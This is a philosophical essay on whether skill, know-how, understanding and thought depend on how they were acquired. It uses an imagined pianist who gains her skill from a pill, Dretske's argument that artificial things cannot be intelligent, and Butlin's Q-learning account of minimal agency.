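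In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks when a pupil first reads, where reading means turning written words into spoken ones, with or without understanding. He imagines a school that trains people to serve as reading machines. A newcomer looks at a word and makes a sound that happens to be right. A visitor says the newcomer is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The newcomer keeps getting words right, and after a while the teacher says, "Now he can read!" Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher was wrong about the first word or the pupil began to read only later.

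Wittgenstein thinks that the question of which word a pupil read first has no answer unless we invent one, say by ruling that the first word anyone reads is the first in a run of 50 correct words. The change was in the pupil's behaviour over a stretch of time, and it makes no sense to look for the first word he spoke in his new state. By contrast, if a machine turned marks into sounds as a player piano turns holes in a paper roll into notes, an engineer could say that it read only once certain wires were in place.

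One might object that the pupil is like the machine, and that a neurologist who knew enough could say when the right connection formed in the pupil's brain. Wittgenstein replies that we suppose this because we feel it must be so, though we haven't discovered that it is. This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the neurologist would fail. The example does show that teachers can distinguish readers from non-readers without a neurologist's help.

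A special feeling doesn't distinguish reading from reciting by heart either. Someone who has memorised a Russian sentence can pretend to read it from the page, and may well feel that he is pretending. But a drugged man might read an unfamiliar text fluently while feeling that he was reciting it by heart, and few people would deny that he was reading.

A more promising suggestion is that readers derive the sounds from the letters by a rule. Wittgenstein asks what we know about such a pupil, beyond the fact that we taught him the alphabet and that he then read the words aloud. The teaching is a fact about his past, so here his history does seem to contribute to the description. Wittgenstein then changes the task to copying print into handwriting, where the pupil can show that he is using a rule by consulting a table of printed and handwritten letters. If he always writes b for A and c for B,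 he is still deriving his letters from the table, though not in the way his teacher meant. If he keeps changing his method, it becomes harder and harder to distinguish from guessing, and there is no sharp line where the derivation stops.

Wittgenstein concludes that we use different criteria for reading in different circumstances. Depending on the case, a person who only seems to read may be unable to read the next word or may ignore the table in front of him, and both are present failings.

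### Second nature and the case for upbringing

A second nature is a capacity that someone had to learn but that has become a natural part of how she lives, such as speaking her first language. Ryle counts both habits and skills as second natures. John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), uses the idea more ambitiously to explain how human beings, born mere animals, become thinkers through upbringing, above all by learning a language. The language already contains connections between ideas, including what is a reason for what. A child comes to recognise those reasons by growing up among people who respond to them.

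This suggests an argument that upbringing is essential to some capacities. Consoling well means responding to what a particular person needs, which is sometimes silence. Nobody can teach this ability as a list of maxims. Ryle imagines a stupid chess player who memorises every tactical rule a clever opponent can think of, and still plays stupidly because he doesn't know when to apply them. Rewarding and punishing particular answers isn't enough either, because it leaves open what the pupil is responding to, as the first four squares did. That leaves taking part in a practice with people who can correct you. And since the practice settles what counts as correct, a creature that had never taken part might match everyone's responses without being subject to the same standards.

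Luntley, in *Training, Training, Training*, explains why the step from training to understanding is puzzling. Wittgenstein's German word for training is *Abrichtung*, which according to Luntley applies only to animals and suggests whipping horses. Many commentators nevertheless take Wittgenstein to mean something closer to *Bildung*, a person's formation within a culture. If they are right, the pupil already understands a good deal when the training starts, and nobody has explained how understanding begins. If Wittgenstein meant conditioning, it is a mystery how that could lead to understanding.

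Luntley's solution starts from sport. A beginner can't practise a topspin forehand, because he can't yet hit one. His coach instead has him practise placing his front foot and leaning into the shot until he no longer has to think about it. Novice archers practise keeping their shoulders low. As this becomes automatic, they begin to notice how it feels to draw the bow with the back muscles, and they can then concentrate on that. Luntley argues that learners can attend only to what is slightly beyond what they have already mastered, so what an archer can notice depends on what she has attended to before.

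A defender of upbringing could argue from this that if each stage of practice makes new things noticeable, the stages lead to the skill and also determine what the skilled person is aware of when she exercises it. Someone who had skipped them might shoot as straight as an archer without perceiving the shot as an archer does.

However, this only describes how people normally acquire the skill. Luntley himself says that the finished skill can detach from the exercises, so that an archer with a feel for aiming can shoot accurately without the shoulder routine. If she can drop the routine and keep the skill, it is hard to see why having the skill should require that she once followed it. Her past affects what she notices by giving her abilities that she still has. If someone who had skipped the stages did perceive less, that would also be a present difference between that person and the archer.

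Luntley thinks that harsh training can lead to understanding in human beings because the learner brings an inquisitive kind of attention to it and looks for patterns beyond the examples. So he, too, does not treat upbringing as decisive. He cites a passage in which Wittgenstein's teacher sometimes lets the pupil go his own way and sometimes holds him back, which suggests that the pupil already had a way of going on. He writes that "we have culture because of who and what we are". This would help explain why a child gets more out of training than a seal does, but the explanation would then lie in the learner rather than the training.

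The point about standards is harder to dismiss. A community's practice does seem to settle what counts as good English or a legal move in chess, but it doesn't follow that every speaker and player must have had the usual schooling. Answering to a standard may only require that a person now reconsiders what they said when corrected, and changes it if the critic is right.

In *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017) deny that Ryle makes past learning a condition of every skill, though a later chapter of *The Concept of Mind* may suggest that he does. Ryle says there that a soldier's obediently fixing his bayonet implies that he has learned some lessons and not forgotten them, whereas a bird can migrate without having learned to. On their reading, a skill is something about which it makes sense to ask when a person learned it, who taught him and whether it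 was difficult, even if a prodigy could answer that he never had to learn. They compare this with Elizabeth Anscombe's account of intentional action, in which it makes sense to ask why someone acted intentionally, even if the answer is "for no particular reason".

Bäckström and Gustafsson regard prodigies as peripheral cases. They find it hardly intelligible that a human being should just know how to speak English or play chess at the first attempt. They may be right about human beings, but this falls far short of showing that the learning is part of the resulting capacity.

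Bäckström and Gustafsson's reading of Ryle connects skill with learning without requiring each skilled person to have a particular past. However, we can use it to identify skills only if we already know which kind of learning counts, since people also say that seals learn tricks and that networks learn from data. Bäckström and Gustafsson answer that Ryle means learning that develops the pupil's own judgement. They accept that this is circular, because skill and judgement are among the ideas that learning was meant to clarify. They don't consider this a fault, because they want to show how the concepts are related, not to define one in terms of the others. But because of the circularity, someone who doubts whether a machine has a skill can't settle the matter by asking whether the machine really learned it.

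## Skill and understanding acquired without practice

We can easily imagine a pianist who never had to practise, though nobody has met one. Vera has never touched a piano. One evening she takes a pill that rearranges her brain while she sleeps, and in the morning she plays a Chopin nocturne as well as a professional would.

A weak version of Vera's pill might install a hundred pieces that she can only play straight through, like a player piano. A strong version would let her do whatever a trained pianist can do, such as read a new score, choose her own fingering or slow down when a singer needs a breath. The weak pill obviously leaves out some of a pianist's abilities, so it is a poor test of whether practice itself matters. If something is still missing with the strong pill, it is probably a fact about her past.

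People who hear the story tend to ask whether Vera can really play. They might be asking about her ability, skill, know-how or understanding, and the answer may differ for each.

### Ability

In *Skill*, Pavese (2026) reserves the word "ability" for capacities to act. The Earth and a dancer can both spin, but only the dancer has an ability to spin. On this account, someone with a general ability to do something would succeed in most situations where she tried, as long as they were at least as normal as her present one. A drug that makes a French speaker freeze therefore doesn't remove her ability to speak French. A general ability also has to be intrinsic to the agent, so Vera would not have one if an engineer in the next room were moving her fingers by radio.

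After taking the strong pill, Vera meets this condition, which concerns what would happen if she tried, not how she came to be this way. Pavese thinks the condition may not be sufficient, but the problem cases are people who are in a coma or have a phobia, and neither applies to Vera. None of this supports the constitutive claim.

An ability in this sense doesn't require skill or know-how, though. In one of Pavese's examples, Susie believes that her smoking annoys John, but he just dislikes seeing her with something between her lips. She succeeds whenever she tries to annoy him, but she isn't skilled at it. In *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, Piñeros Glasscock cites the example of a dancer who can perform Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore, because her movements happen to match the signals, but who doesn't know how to perform it. To have more than Susie and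 the dancer do, Vera must be able to play because she means to.

### Whether a skill has to be learned

Pavese defines a skill as an ability to do something intentionally that the person who has it can control and improve. Control includes adjusting when the aim changes. A beginner on the banjo can play a song in only one way, while an expert can add notes, drop them, or make a mistake on purpose. A gymnastics coach also makes a mistake on purpose when she demonstrates the wrong shoulder position. The strong pill would let Vera vary her piano playing in these ways, and she could still improve.

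But Pavese also calls skills "actively learned", and explains that acquiring one is an exercise of agency. Vera exercised agency only when she swallowed the pill, and she slept through the rest of the process. If "actively learned" describes how each person acquired the skill, the definition requires a developmental history, and Vera has no skill.

Much of the argument needs only a weaker condition, that a skill is the kind of thing people can acquire by learning. Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, distinguishes skills from instincts by how much they depend on surroundings. Nearly all healthy members of a species develop its instincts in any normal environment, whereas people learn to sail only if they live near water. By this test, piano playing is a skill even in Vera, who would not have it without the pill.

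Having learned to do something is not enough for having the skill. Pavese describes people with apraxia, a disorder that often follows a stroke, who can't make the sign of the cross on request but make it automatically when they enter a church. They have lost the skill and kept only the habit, although their history of learning hasn't changed. In a footnote, Pavese sides with those who define expertise by the quality of a performance rather than by a history of practice. If skill did require such a history, it would follow, oddly, that Vera is an expert pianist with no skill at the piano.

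Even the requirement that learning be active depends on what the learning produces. Pavese argues that learning from rewards can be active, and cites experiments in which people press different buttons for two snacks and one snack then loses its appeal. Psychologists call someone's learning model-based if she now presses less for that snack, meaning that she chose with the goal in mind, and model-free if she carries on as before. Pavese thinks only model-based learning is a good model of how people acquire skills. But the experimenters identify the kind of learning by testing how people behave afterwards, and Vera could pass a similar test at the piano.

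Pavese offers the definition as a refinement of ordinary usage, much as chemists redefined "acid" from something sour that turns litmus red to something that donates protons. The comparison favours a definition that ignores Vera's past, since acetic acid from a factory is as much an acid as acetic acid from wine. Biologists often classify species by origin, so a historical definition of skill would not be absurd, but it would have to help explain something. Once we know how well Vera can control, vary and improve her playing, it isn't clear what more her lack of lessons would explain about it.

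Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, are more explicit about the past, holding that nobody has a skill without having trained to be better than baseline. Most people throw a ball well with one hand and badly with the other, and the good hand has had years of use. This is a fair account of where ordinary people's skill comes from, but in them training and being better than baseline go together, so the example can't show which one is required for skill. Vera has not trained at all, yet she is far above her baseline of the night before.

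Stanley and Krakauer also argue that skill takes knowledge as well as precision of movement, which they call motor acuity, so the pill must contain both. They discuss H.M., a patient who could not form lasting memories of events after brain surgery. Over three days, he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. Neuroscientists have often concluded from his case that motor skill doesn't depend on knowing facts. Stanley and Krakauer reply that acuity alone is not skill, because a tennis player, for example, also has to know which shot to choose and how to begin it.

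So a pill that gave Vera quick, accurate fingers and nothing else would not give her a skill. She would also need to know where to put her hands for the opening chord and what to do if the keys are stiff. She needn't be able to put this knowledge into words. Stanley and Krakauer mention a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights left-handers but can say "this is how" while swinging at one.

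### What practice contributes

In *Longer, Smaller, Faster Stronger*, Fridland asks what practice does to a performance, rather than what practice is for. People practise to improve, and like Luntley's archers, they often work on one part of a movement until it is automatic and they can attend to something else.

Fridland argues, against many philosophers, that automatic movements need not be mindless, because of the way practice organises them. A beginner learning the notes A B C A B C at first has to control six movements, but after practice she has grouped them as [ABC] [ABC] and controls only two units. One process fuses neighbouring movements, and another divides the sequence into short units. People with Parkinson's disease have trouble with the fusing, although they can know the order of the movements as well as anyone. Fridland regards the dividing as a controlled, cognitive process,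 and argues that without it experts would be stuck with long, fused routines that they couldn't adapt.

The weak pill installs routines of this kind. The strong pill would have to leave Vera's movements divided at sensible places, so that she could start from the second phrase or change how it ends. Perhaps no pill could do this, and only practice works on human beings. That would strongly support the causal claim. But Fridland's account describes the organisation that practice produces, and if a pill produced the same organisation, the account would give no further reason to deny that Vera has the skill.

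Requiring practice for skill also makes it hard to say when Vera becomes skilled. Suppose she takes the pill on Sunday night and spends an hour on Tuesday improving one awkward trill. On Wednesday she plays everything else exactly as she did on Monday, so it would be strange to say that the hour gave her the skill of playing the piano. If it didn't, anyone who requires practice has to say how many hours she would need, and what they would add to playing that is already as good as a professional's. A philosopher can still define skill to include a history of practice, which would make the constitutive claim true by definition. But the reasons for defining skill by control and flexibility seem better to me than the reasons for adding a history.

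### Know-how and luck

Many philosophers hold that nobody does a thing intentionally without knowing how to do it. Piñeros Glasscock illustrates the principle with a fair die. People often roll a six, but they can't do it intentionally, because they don't know how. Someone with eyes quick enough to time the throw to get a six would know how, and could do it intentionally. Vera decides to play the nocturne, stops when the phone rings and starts again from the same bar. She is playing intentionally, so by this principle she knows how to play.

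Know-how still usually takes practice. The philosopher Ted Poston points out that you can learn where a museum is just by being told, but you can't learn how to cook paella that way. Piñeros Glasscock replies that telling is sometimes enough for know-how, as when a pharmacist explains that you open a medicine jar by pressing the lid and twisting. It also isn't always enough for facts, since children have to practise before they learn that five sevens are 35. On his view, whether telling is enough depends on whether the learner already has the concepts. Anyone who knows what a lid is can use the pharmacist's instructions, but a beginner has to cook for a while to grasp what sautéing is. This explains how people normally acquire a cook's or a pianist's concepts, but it doesn't show that someone who got those concepts from a pill would lack the know-how.

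A harder problem for Vera is luck. Cath's *Knowing How Without Knowing That* describes Charlie, who wants to change a light bulb but has never seen the end of a bulb or the inside of a fitting. He reads a guide to everyday jobs, finds accurate instructions and understands them perfectly. The guide's author had deliberately filled it with false instructions, but a computer error at the printer's replaced the light bulb entry in a single copy, the one Charlie read, with random text that happened to be a correct set of instructions.

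Cath thinks that Charlie knows how to change a bulb but doesn't know that his method is the way to do it. Charlie has good reason for his belief, but it is true only by accident, like the belief of someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Philosophers call these Gettier cases. If Cath is right, then intellectualists are wrong to say that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, for instance, hold that you know how to do something if you know, in a suitably practical way, that a certain method is a way for you to do it.

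Poston claims more generally that there are no Gettier cases for know-how, but Stanley and Williamson dispute this. Cath points out that his own argument needs only one case in which someone has the know-how without knowing the fact, so it would still hold even if luck sometimes destroyed know-how. An intellectualist could insist that Charlie knows the fact, but would then have to give up the standard view that knowledge can't be a matter of mere luck. She could instead deny that Charlie knows how to change a bulb.

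Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard distinguish intervening luck from environmental luck (Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd 2019, *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*). With intervening luck, something goes wrong between the facts and the belief, and a coincidence puts it right. With environmental luck, nothing goes wrong but it easily could have, as when someone looks at the only real barn in a district full of barn façades. Carter and Pritchard hold that only intervening luck rules out know-how. Charlie's misprint looks like intervening luck, so on their view he wouldn't know how to change a bulb. He would know how if an expert had written his copy and he had picked it by chance from a shelf of sabotaged ones.

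Surveys don't settle the matter. Carter and colleagues gave people pairs of stories, one with luck and one without. Participants who reported no training in philosophy did not think luck threatened knowledge of facts, know-how or understanding, and they were more willing to credit people with know-how in the lucky stories than in the others. Those who reported training were more likely to say that luck destroyed knowledge of facts, and less likely to say that it destroyed know-how. Training may have sharpened their judgement or taught them what philosophers usually say about such stories.

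Neither side in this dispute denies that Charlie knows how to change a bulb merely because he has never changed one. They disagree about whether it matters that his instructions were right by accident. If Carter and Pritchard are correct, the source of know-how does matter to whether someone has it, and the constitutive claim is partly true. But they distinguish between accident and a sound connection with the facts, and an installed capacity can come from either. Vera's pill need not involve intervening luck if its makers modelled it on the brains of good pianists, but it involves a great deal if they were trying to make a sleeping pill and spilled something into the vat.

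It would also be hard to argue that Vera's luck counts against her for long. Once Charlie has changed a bulb and seen it light up, he has better evidence than the book. Once Vera has heard a few pieces come out right, she too has evidence that doesn't depend on the pill's makers.

Someone can also have know-how while being wrong about where she got it. In another of Cath's examples, Jodie learns to juggle from a clown on Saturday. On Sunday, a device that detects her false memories and is rarely wrong sounds an alarm. She concludes that the lesson never happened and that she doesn't know how to juggle. The device is mistaken this time, and she still seems to know how.

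### Understanding

Vera could play like a professional without understanding why pianists do what they do. When pianists play a C major scale with the right hand, they pass the thumb under after the third note. In F major they do it after the fourth, because that note is B flat, a black key, which is short, raised and awkward for the thumb. A pill could make Vera's thumb move correctly and leave her unable to say why, and a strict teacher could do the same to a pupil.

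Alison Hills, in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), lists what people can do if they understand why something is so. Applied to the scale, her list requires Vera to be able to:

- follow someone else's explanation of the fingering;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude, from the fact that the fourth note is a black key, that her thumb should not go there;
- supply that reason when someone shows her the fingering;
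- draw similar conclusions and give similar reasons for scales she has not met.

Carter and colleagues note that Hills thinks someone could know the fact without having all these abilities. A pupil whose teacher has told her "it's because of the black key" might know why the thumb goes where it does and still not know where to put it in E flat major. Every ability on the list concerns what a person can do now, so a pill that supplied them all would give Vera understanding by Hills's standard. Ten years of practice would not, unless it also supplied them.

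Philosophers separately dispute whether understanding can come by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), imagines someone who can correctly answer any question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. If her information were true only by accident, she wouldn't have knowledge, but Kvanvig thinks she would still have understanding because she grasps how the facts fit together. Kevin Morris also defends understanding by luck, but Stephen Grimm argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck threatens both.

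Pritchard takes a middle position. In his example, a man comes home to find his house on fire and asks someone in a firefighter's uniform what happened. She says faulty wiring caused it, which is true. Pritchard argues that if she is on her way to a fancy-dress party and made up her answer, the man doesn't understand why his house burned down. If she is a real firefighter who happens to be standing among party-goers in the same costume, he does understand, but he doesn't have knowledge because his belief could too easily have been false. The man's young son might know from his father that faulty wiring caused the fire, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down if he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

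The son lacks something now, and checking him against Hills's list would reveal it. But the father can explain and infer just as much after talking to the party-goer in the costume as after talking to the firefighter, so if Hills's list is complete, Kvanvig is right and the costume doesn't matter. Pritchard requires more, because he regards understanding as a cognitive achievement, a success credited mainly to the person's own cognitive ability.

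If a pill simply put the explanation of the F major fingering into Vera's head, most of the credit would belong to the pill's makers, and Pritchard would have a reason to say that she doesn't understand the fingering. But if the pill gave her a pianist's ability to reason about fingering, and she then worked out where her thumb should go in E flat major, that success would be hers. So even if credit matters, the constitutive claim would apply to the particular things someone understands, not to the capacity by which she comes to understand them.

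### Mr Truetemp

In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer describes a man, Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon implants a device in his head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate beliefs about it. He finds himself thinking it is 104 degrees, and it is. He has no idea why such thoughts occur to him, and he never checks them. Lehrer concludes that he doesn't know what the temperature is. Some philosophers think he does know, since his beliefs come from a reliable process.

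Lehrer's reason for denying that Mr Truetemp knows the temperature doesn't depend on the implant. It would apply just as well if he had been born with a nerve that did the same job, because he would still have accurate thoughts that he couldn't account for and never checked. Now suppose that he has the implant but finds out about it. He compares his thoughts with thermometers for a month and notices that they go wrong when he stands near an oven. Most people would now say that he knows the temperature. He still has the implant, but he has gained the connection he lacked before between these beliefs and the rest of what he thinks.

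Carter wants to add a condition on how knowledge originates. Tweedt's *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of Carter's 2022 book of the same name, reports Carter's view that knowledge and know-how must come about through the subject and not because an external device compelled them. Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, stresses how bold this is, because Carter thinks a belief could meet every other condition on knowledge and still fail this one. Mr Truetemp might therefore still lack knowledge even if he checked his thermometers.

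Compulsion alone doesn't rule out knowledge, however. As Stanley and Krakauer observe, a person with normal sight looking at a table in good light can't help believing that a table is in front of her, yet she knows it is. Relying on an external device doesn't rule out knowledge either. A woman with a cochlear implant hears the doorbell, can't help believing that somebody has rung it, and knows that somebody has. A defender of Carter could say that she has made the implant part of how she finds things out. That seems true, but it describes how she now uses the implant, and Mr Truetemp could come to use his in the same way.

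According to Robertson (2024), in *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How*, Carter's account also requires people exercising know-how to have a certain grasp of the mechanism by which they act. Robertson argues that Carter fails to answer the worry that this excludes less sophisticated agents. Vera could perhaps meet the requirement by reading about her pill, while many people who learned to play in the ordinary way have never thought about the mechanism.

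On her first morning, Vera is a little like Mr Truetemp. The thought that her fourth finger belongs on B flat comes to her from nowhere, and she has no idea yet whether it is right. She can check it by trying it, comparing it with other fingerings and asking a teacher. A trained pianist will usually have done this checking while learning, but Vera has to do it afterwards.

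## Dretske's argument that thought requires learning

On Vera's first morning at the piano, she reads a B flat in the score and her fourth finger goes to the right key because the makers of the pill arranged her brain that way. She has not checked the fingering, though she can do so later. In the 1980s, the American philosopher Fred Dretske developed a theory that a thought governs what someone does only if that individual's own learning connected the thought to the behaviour. On this theory, Vera's thoughts about the notes also would not govern where her fingers go until she has learned something at the keyboard, however well she plays. Dretske used the same theory to argue that nothing artificial can be intelligent.

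Butlin, who builds his account of agency on Dretske's, illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Three things have to be true of the bird:

1. It has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings. In this case, its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view.
2. It learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state. While exploring, it pecks at a red pellet and likes the taste, and after a few more pellets the visual state comes to cause pecking.
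3. It learns this partly because of the correlation. If the state had occurred just as often with no pellet there, pecking would seldom have paid off and the connection would not have formed.

Before training, the bird's visual state already carried information about red pellets. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, compare this kind of information to a wide tree ring in a dry region, which indicates a year of good rain whether or not anyone looks at it. After training, the bird uses the state as a sign of red pellets. Dretske says the state now represents them, and that being in it amounts to thinking that red pellets are there.

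### Why the thermostat opens the garage

The argument depends mostly on the third condition. To explain it, Lockery and Stich describe a house where the garage door opens by itself one warm afternoon. The triggering cause is that the heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. A visitor could know all this and still wonder why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner found that opening the garage cools the house, wants the dog to get out in warm weather, or thought it would be funny. These would be structuring causes, which explain why the system is set up so that this state leads to this movement.

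Dretske wanted to show that people's reasons can explain what they do even if nerve impulses cause every movement they make. He argued that reasons belong to the structuring explanation, which explains why a brain state causes one movement rather than another. Suppose a light comes on in a rat's cage and the rat presses a lever. A neuroscientist could in principle trace the whole chain from eye to paw. But the brain state leads to pressing the lever rather than scratching because it indicated the light, and pressing the lever had brought food only when the light was on. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain the behaviour, and this is compatible with nerve impulses causing the movement.

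A dictionary can prop open a door, but its definition of "aardvark" has nothing to do with why the door stays open. A state inside an animal could likewise have a meaning and cause a movement without the meaning making any difference. Dretske's third condition excludes such cases.

Lockery and Stich think the theory fits what neuroscientists know about conditioning in animals but is a poor model of human thought, as one of their own examples suggests. A man goes to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. If he were expecting a guest who had just given up alcohol, the same belief might lead him to lock the fridge. He may also have got the belief from a note on the door, in which case no history of rewards connected it to a particular movement. A defender of Dretske could say that learning gave the man the concepts of drink and kitchen, and that he now combines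 them freely. This may be true, but it ties thought to learning much more loosely than in the rat's case.

### The argument of 1993

In *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), Dretske used his theory to argue against artificial intelligence. According to *Intelligence as a measure of information conversation ratio*, a reader's notes on the paper, he distinguished two views of intelligence. On the first, which he associated with philosophers, intelligence is like money, which everyone has in some amount. On the second, it is like wealth, which only people with more than the average have. His argument concerns the first view, so a chess computer might beat everyone alive and still have no intelligence in this sense.

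With his theory of thought supplying the middle steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A thing is intelligent only if its thoughts govern some of what it does.
2. A thought governs behaviour only if its content, meaning what it represents, helps to explain the behaviour.
3. Content helps to explain behaviour only if the thing learned to behave that way because of what its internal state indicated.
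4. In an artificial thing, a designer put the connections between states and behaviour in place, so the thing did not learn them.
5. Therefore, no artificial thing is intelligent.

A thermostat shows why the third premise mentions learning. An engineer connected the metal strip to the furnace because the strip bends with the temperature, so what the strip indicates helps explain the connection. But it does so only through what the engineer knew and wanted, and if her thoughts are themselves unexplained, the thermostat does little to explain how anything comes to think. In the rat, the connection can form without anyone understanding it. That makes learning a good place to look for the origin of thought, though it does not yet show that thoughts can have no other origin.

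### Could evolution or design do the same?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, had already questioned the third premise. As Butlin reports the objection, evolution or a designer could connect the environment, the internal state and the behaviour, so it isn't clear why learning has to do so. For example, a chick might peck at red things within an hour of hatching because its ancestors ate better if they pecked at red berries. The correlation between redness and berries would then help to explain why seeing red makes such chicks peck. If the trained bird thinks that a red pellet is there, we need a reason to deny that the chick has a similar thought.

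One reply is that without the learning requirement, too many things would have thoughts. A thermostat, for example, has a state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. Dretske's example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the flowers to change, but few people would say that thought governs the colour change.

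Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, and he is right. It shows that Dretske needs some further condition, but requiring the ability to combine several pieces of information, or to reach the same result in different ways, would exclude the plant too. Requiring learning may also exclude too little. A thermostat with two unlabelled switches could try each of them when the room is cold and keep using whichever one warms the room. It would have learned which switch to use, but it wouldn't seem much more of a thinker than an ordinary thermostat.

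A defender of Dretske could add that selection explains why the chick's species consists of birds with this connection, but perhaps not why this particular chick has it. The chick would have hatched with the connection even if every red berry had vanished the day before, whereas the trained bird's connection depends on pellets that it ate itself. This is a real difference in history, and it may come with a difference in what the birds can do now. If red food started to taste foul, the trained bird might soon leave it alone, while the chick might go on pecking. But then the chick would lack a present ability to adjust, and a chick that hatched with that ability too would lack only the history.

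Butlin suggests that the learning requirement might rest on autonomy, meaning that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. He admits that a full justification would need more, and grants Dretske the requirement so that he can examine a different part of the theory.

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske's paper, suggests a compromise. It distinguishes between how a system acquires an internal state and how that state comes to represent something. Even if representing takes interaction with the world, an engineer could install the state in advance, "destined" to represent a particular thing once the interaction begins. Vera's case would be similar. The pill supplies the connection between B flat and her fourth finger, and if she keeps using that connection because it produces the right note, her own experience has begun to explain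 why it is there.

The compromise preserves Dretske's requirement but makes it easy to satisfy. If one evening at the piano is enough, a machine with excellent factory settings might need only a short time in use before thoughts governed its behaviour. Dretske could insist on a longer period, but he would face the same difficulty as someone who says Vera needs a certain number of hours of practice before she has a skill.

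### Is a trained network designed?

The fourth premise looks weaker when applied to a neural network than to a program whose rules a person typed in. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but they don't choose the weights themselves and often can't say what a particular weight is for.

Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It learns from labelled pictures much as a language model learns from recorded text, through small changes to its weights that make the correct label more probable. Eventually, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and leads to a high probability for "panda". Training preserves the connection between the pattern and this output because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore seems to meet all three of Dretske's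 conditions, even though it is entirely artificial.

Butlin finds Dretske's conclusion surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in networks in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. The word "artificial" may partly explain it. People sink the concrete for an artificial reef, but the coral grows there. Likewise, a network can be an artificial object even though nobody set its connections, and Dretske's argument applies only to connections that somebody set.

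He might reply that people are still doing the structuring, since someone who could already recognise pandas supplied each label. Dupoux and colleagues make a related point when they say that current AI outsources its learning to human experts. But an experimenter also decided that the rat would get food for pressing the lever when the light was on. If the rat still learned for itself, then people's arranging AlexNet's feedback isn't enough to show that AlexNet didn't. Unlike food, the labels specify the correct answer, but Butlin uses this difference to decide which systems are agents, not which ones learn.

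### When learning produces an agent

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet meets them but doesn't pursue any goal. It performs a function, as a heart does, and nobody thinks a heart is an agent. He proposes that a system is an agent only if its learning was sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, meaning their value in making later rewards possible.

A small game shows what this sensitivity involves. A program starts in a room with a key in it. Picking up the key earns nothing, but the program can then open a door, which earns 1 point and ends the round. The program learns by a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for each move of the total reward that will follow from it. After every move, it revises the estimate like this:

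new estimate = old estimate + α × (R + γ × best next estimate − old estimate)

R is the reward the move has just earned. The "best next estimate" is the highest estimate for any move the program could make next, or zero if the round is over. The discount, γ, makes later rewards worth slightly less than immediate ones. The learning rate, α, determines how far each experience shifts the estimate. Here γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and all the estimates start at zero.

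In the first round, picking up the key earns nothing and leads to a move that the program so far values at zero, so the estimate for the key stays at zero. Opening the door earns 1 point, so its estimate becomes:

0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5

In the second round, picking up the key again earns nothing, but it now leads to a move worth 0.5, so the estimate for the key becomes:

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225

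The key has gained value even though reaching it has never scored a point. In a longer game, credit would pass back in the same way to whichever move brought the program to the key.

Now add a coin to the room, worth 0.3 of a point, and let taking it end the round. The estimates after each try are:

| Tries | Pick up the key | Open the door | Take the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
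| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.2625 |

After one try, the estimate for the coin is higher than the estimate for the key. The estimates are equal after two tries, and the key's is higher after three, even though the coin brings an immediate reward and the key never brings one. With enough tries, the estimates approach 0.9 for the key and 0.3 for the coin.

A second program could learn the same game by supervised learning, from a recording of an expert who always picks up the key and opens the door. Suppose somebody had bricked up the door after the expert finished playing. The second program's training would have been the same, because it depends only on the recording. The Q-learner would have found that the key was useless and learned to take the coin instead.

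Other methods besides Q-learning pass Butlin's test. Some programs learn what each move leads to and then calculate several moves ahead, while others play many complete rounds and average the totals that followed each move. Butlin excludes a program that plans ahead using a map its programmer supplied, because it hasn't learned anything. He also generally excludes programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling a lever doesn't change what the program faces next.

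Some of these verdicts are odd. For example, the Q-learner in the game counts as an agent although it stores only three numbers, while a planner with a perfect map of a city does not. Butlin says that he is describing only minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and everything else, and that human plans and emotions go far beyond it. Still, someone who thought looking ahead mattered more than learning would define agency differently.

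### The copy of an agent

After training, both programs make the same moves when the door is in its usual place. Under Butlin's constitutive claim, still only the first is an agent. He also accepts that an exact replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

He sees that neither of his two ingredients alone excludes the copying program. The program learned to produce its moves selectively, and in a sense it picks up the key because of the key's instrumental value, since that is why the expert did. But instrumental value entered the program's history only through the expert whose moves were recorded, while the Q-learner's own method of learning responded to it.

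Butlin thinks this matters even if the moves are the same, because it affects what each system is supposed to do. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that natural selection and learning from feedback can both give things functions. This account excludes cases like the fallen branch in the lane. Parts of the copying program have functions, but Butlin thinks a goal belongs to a whole system, and only if its learning favoured outputs for what they contributed to reward over a series of moves.

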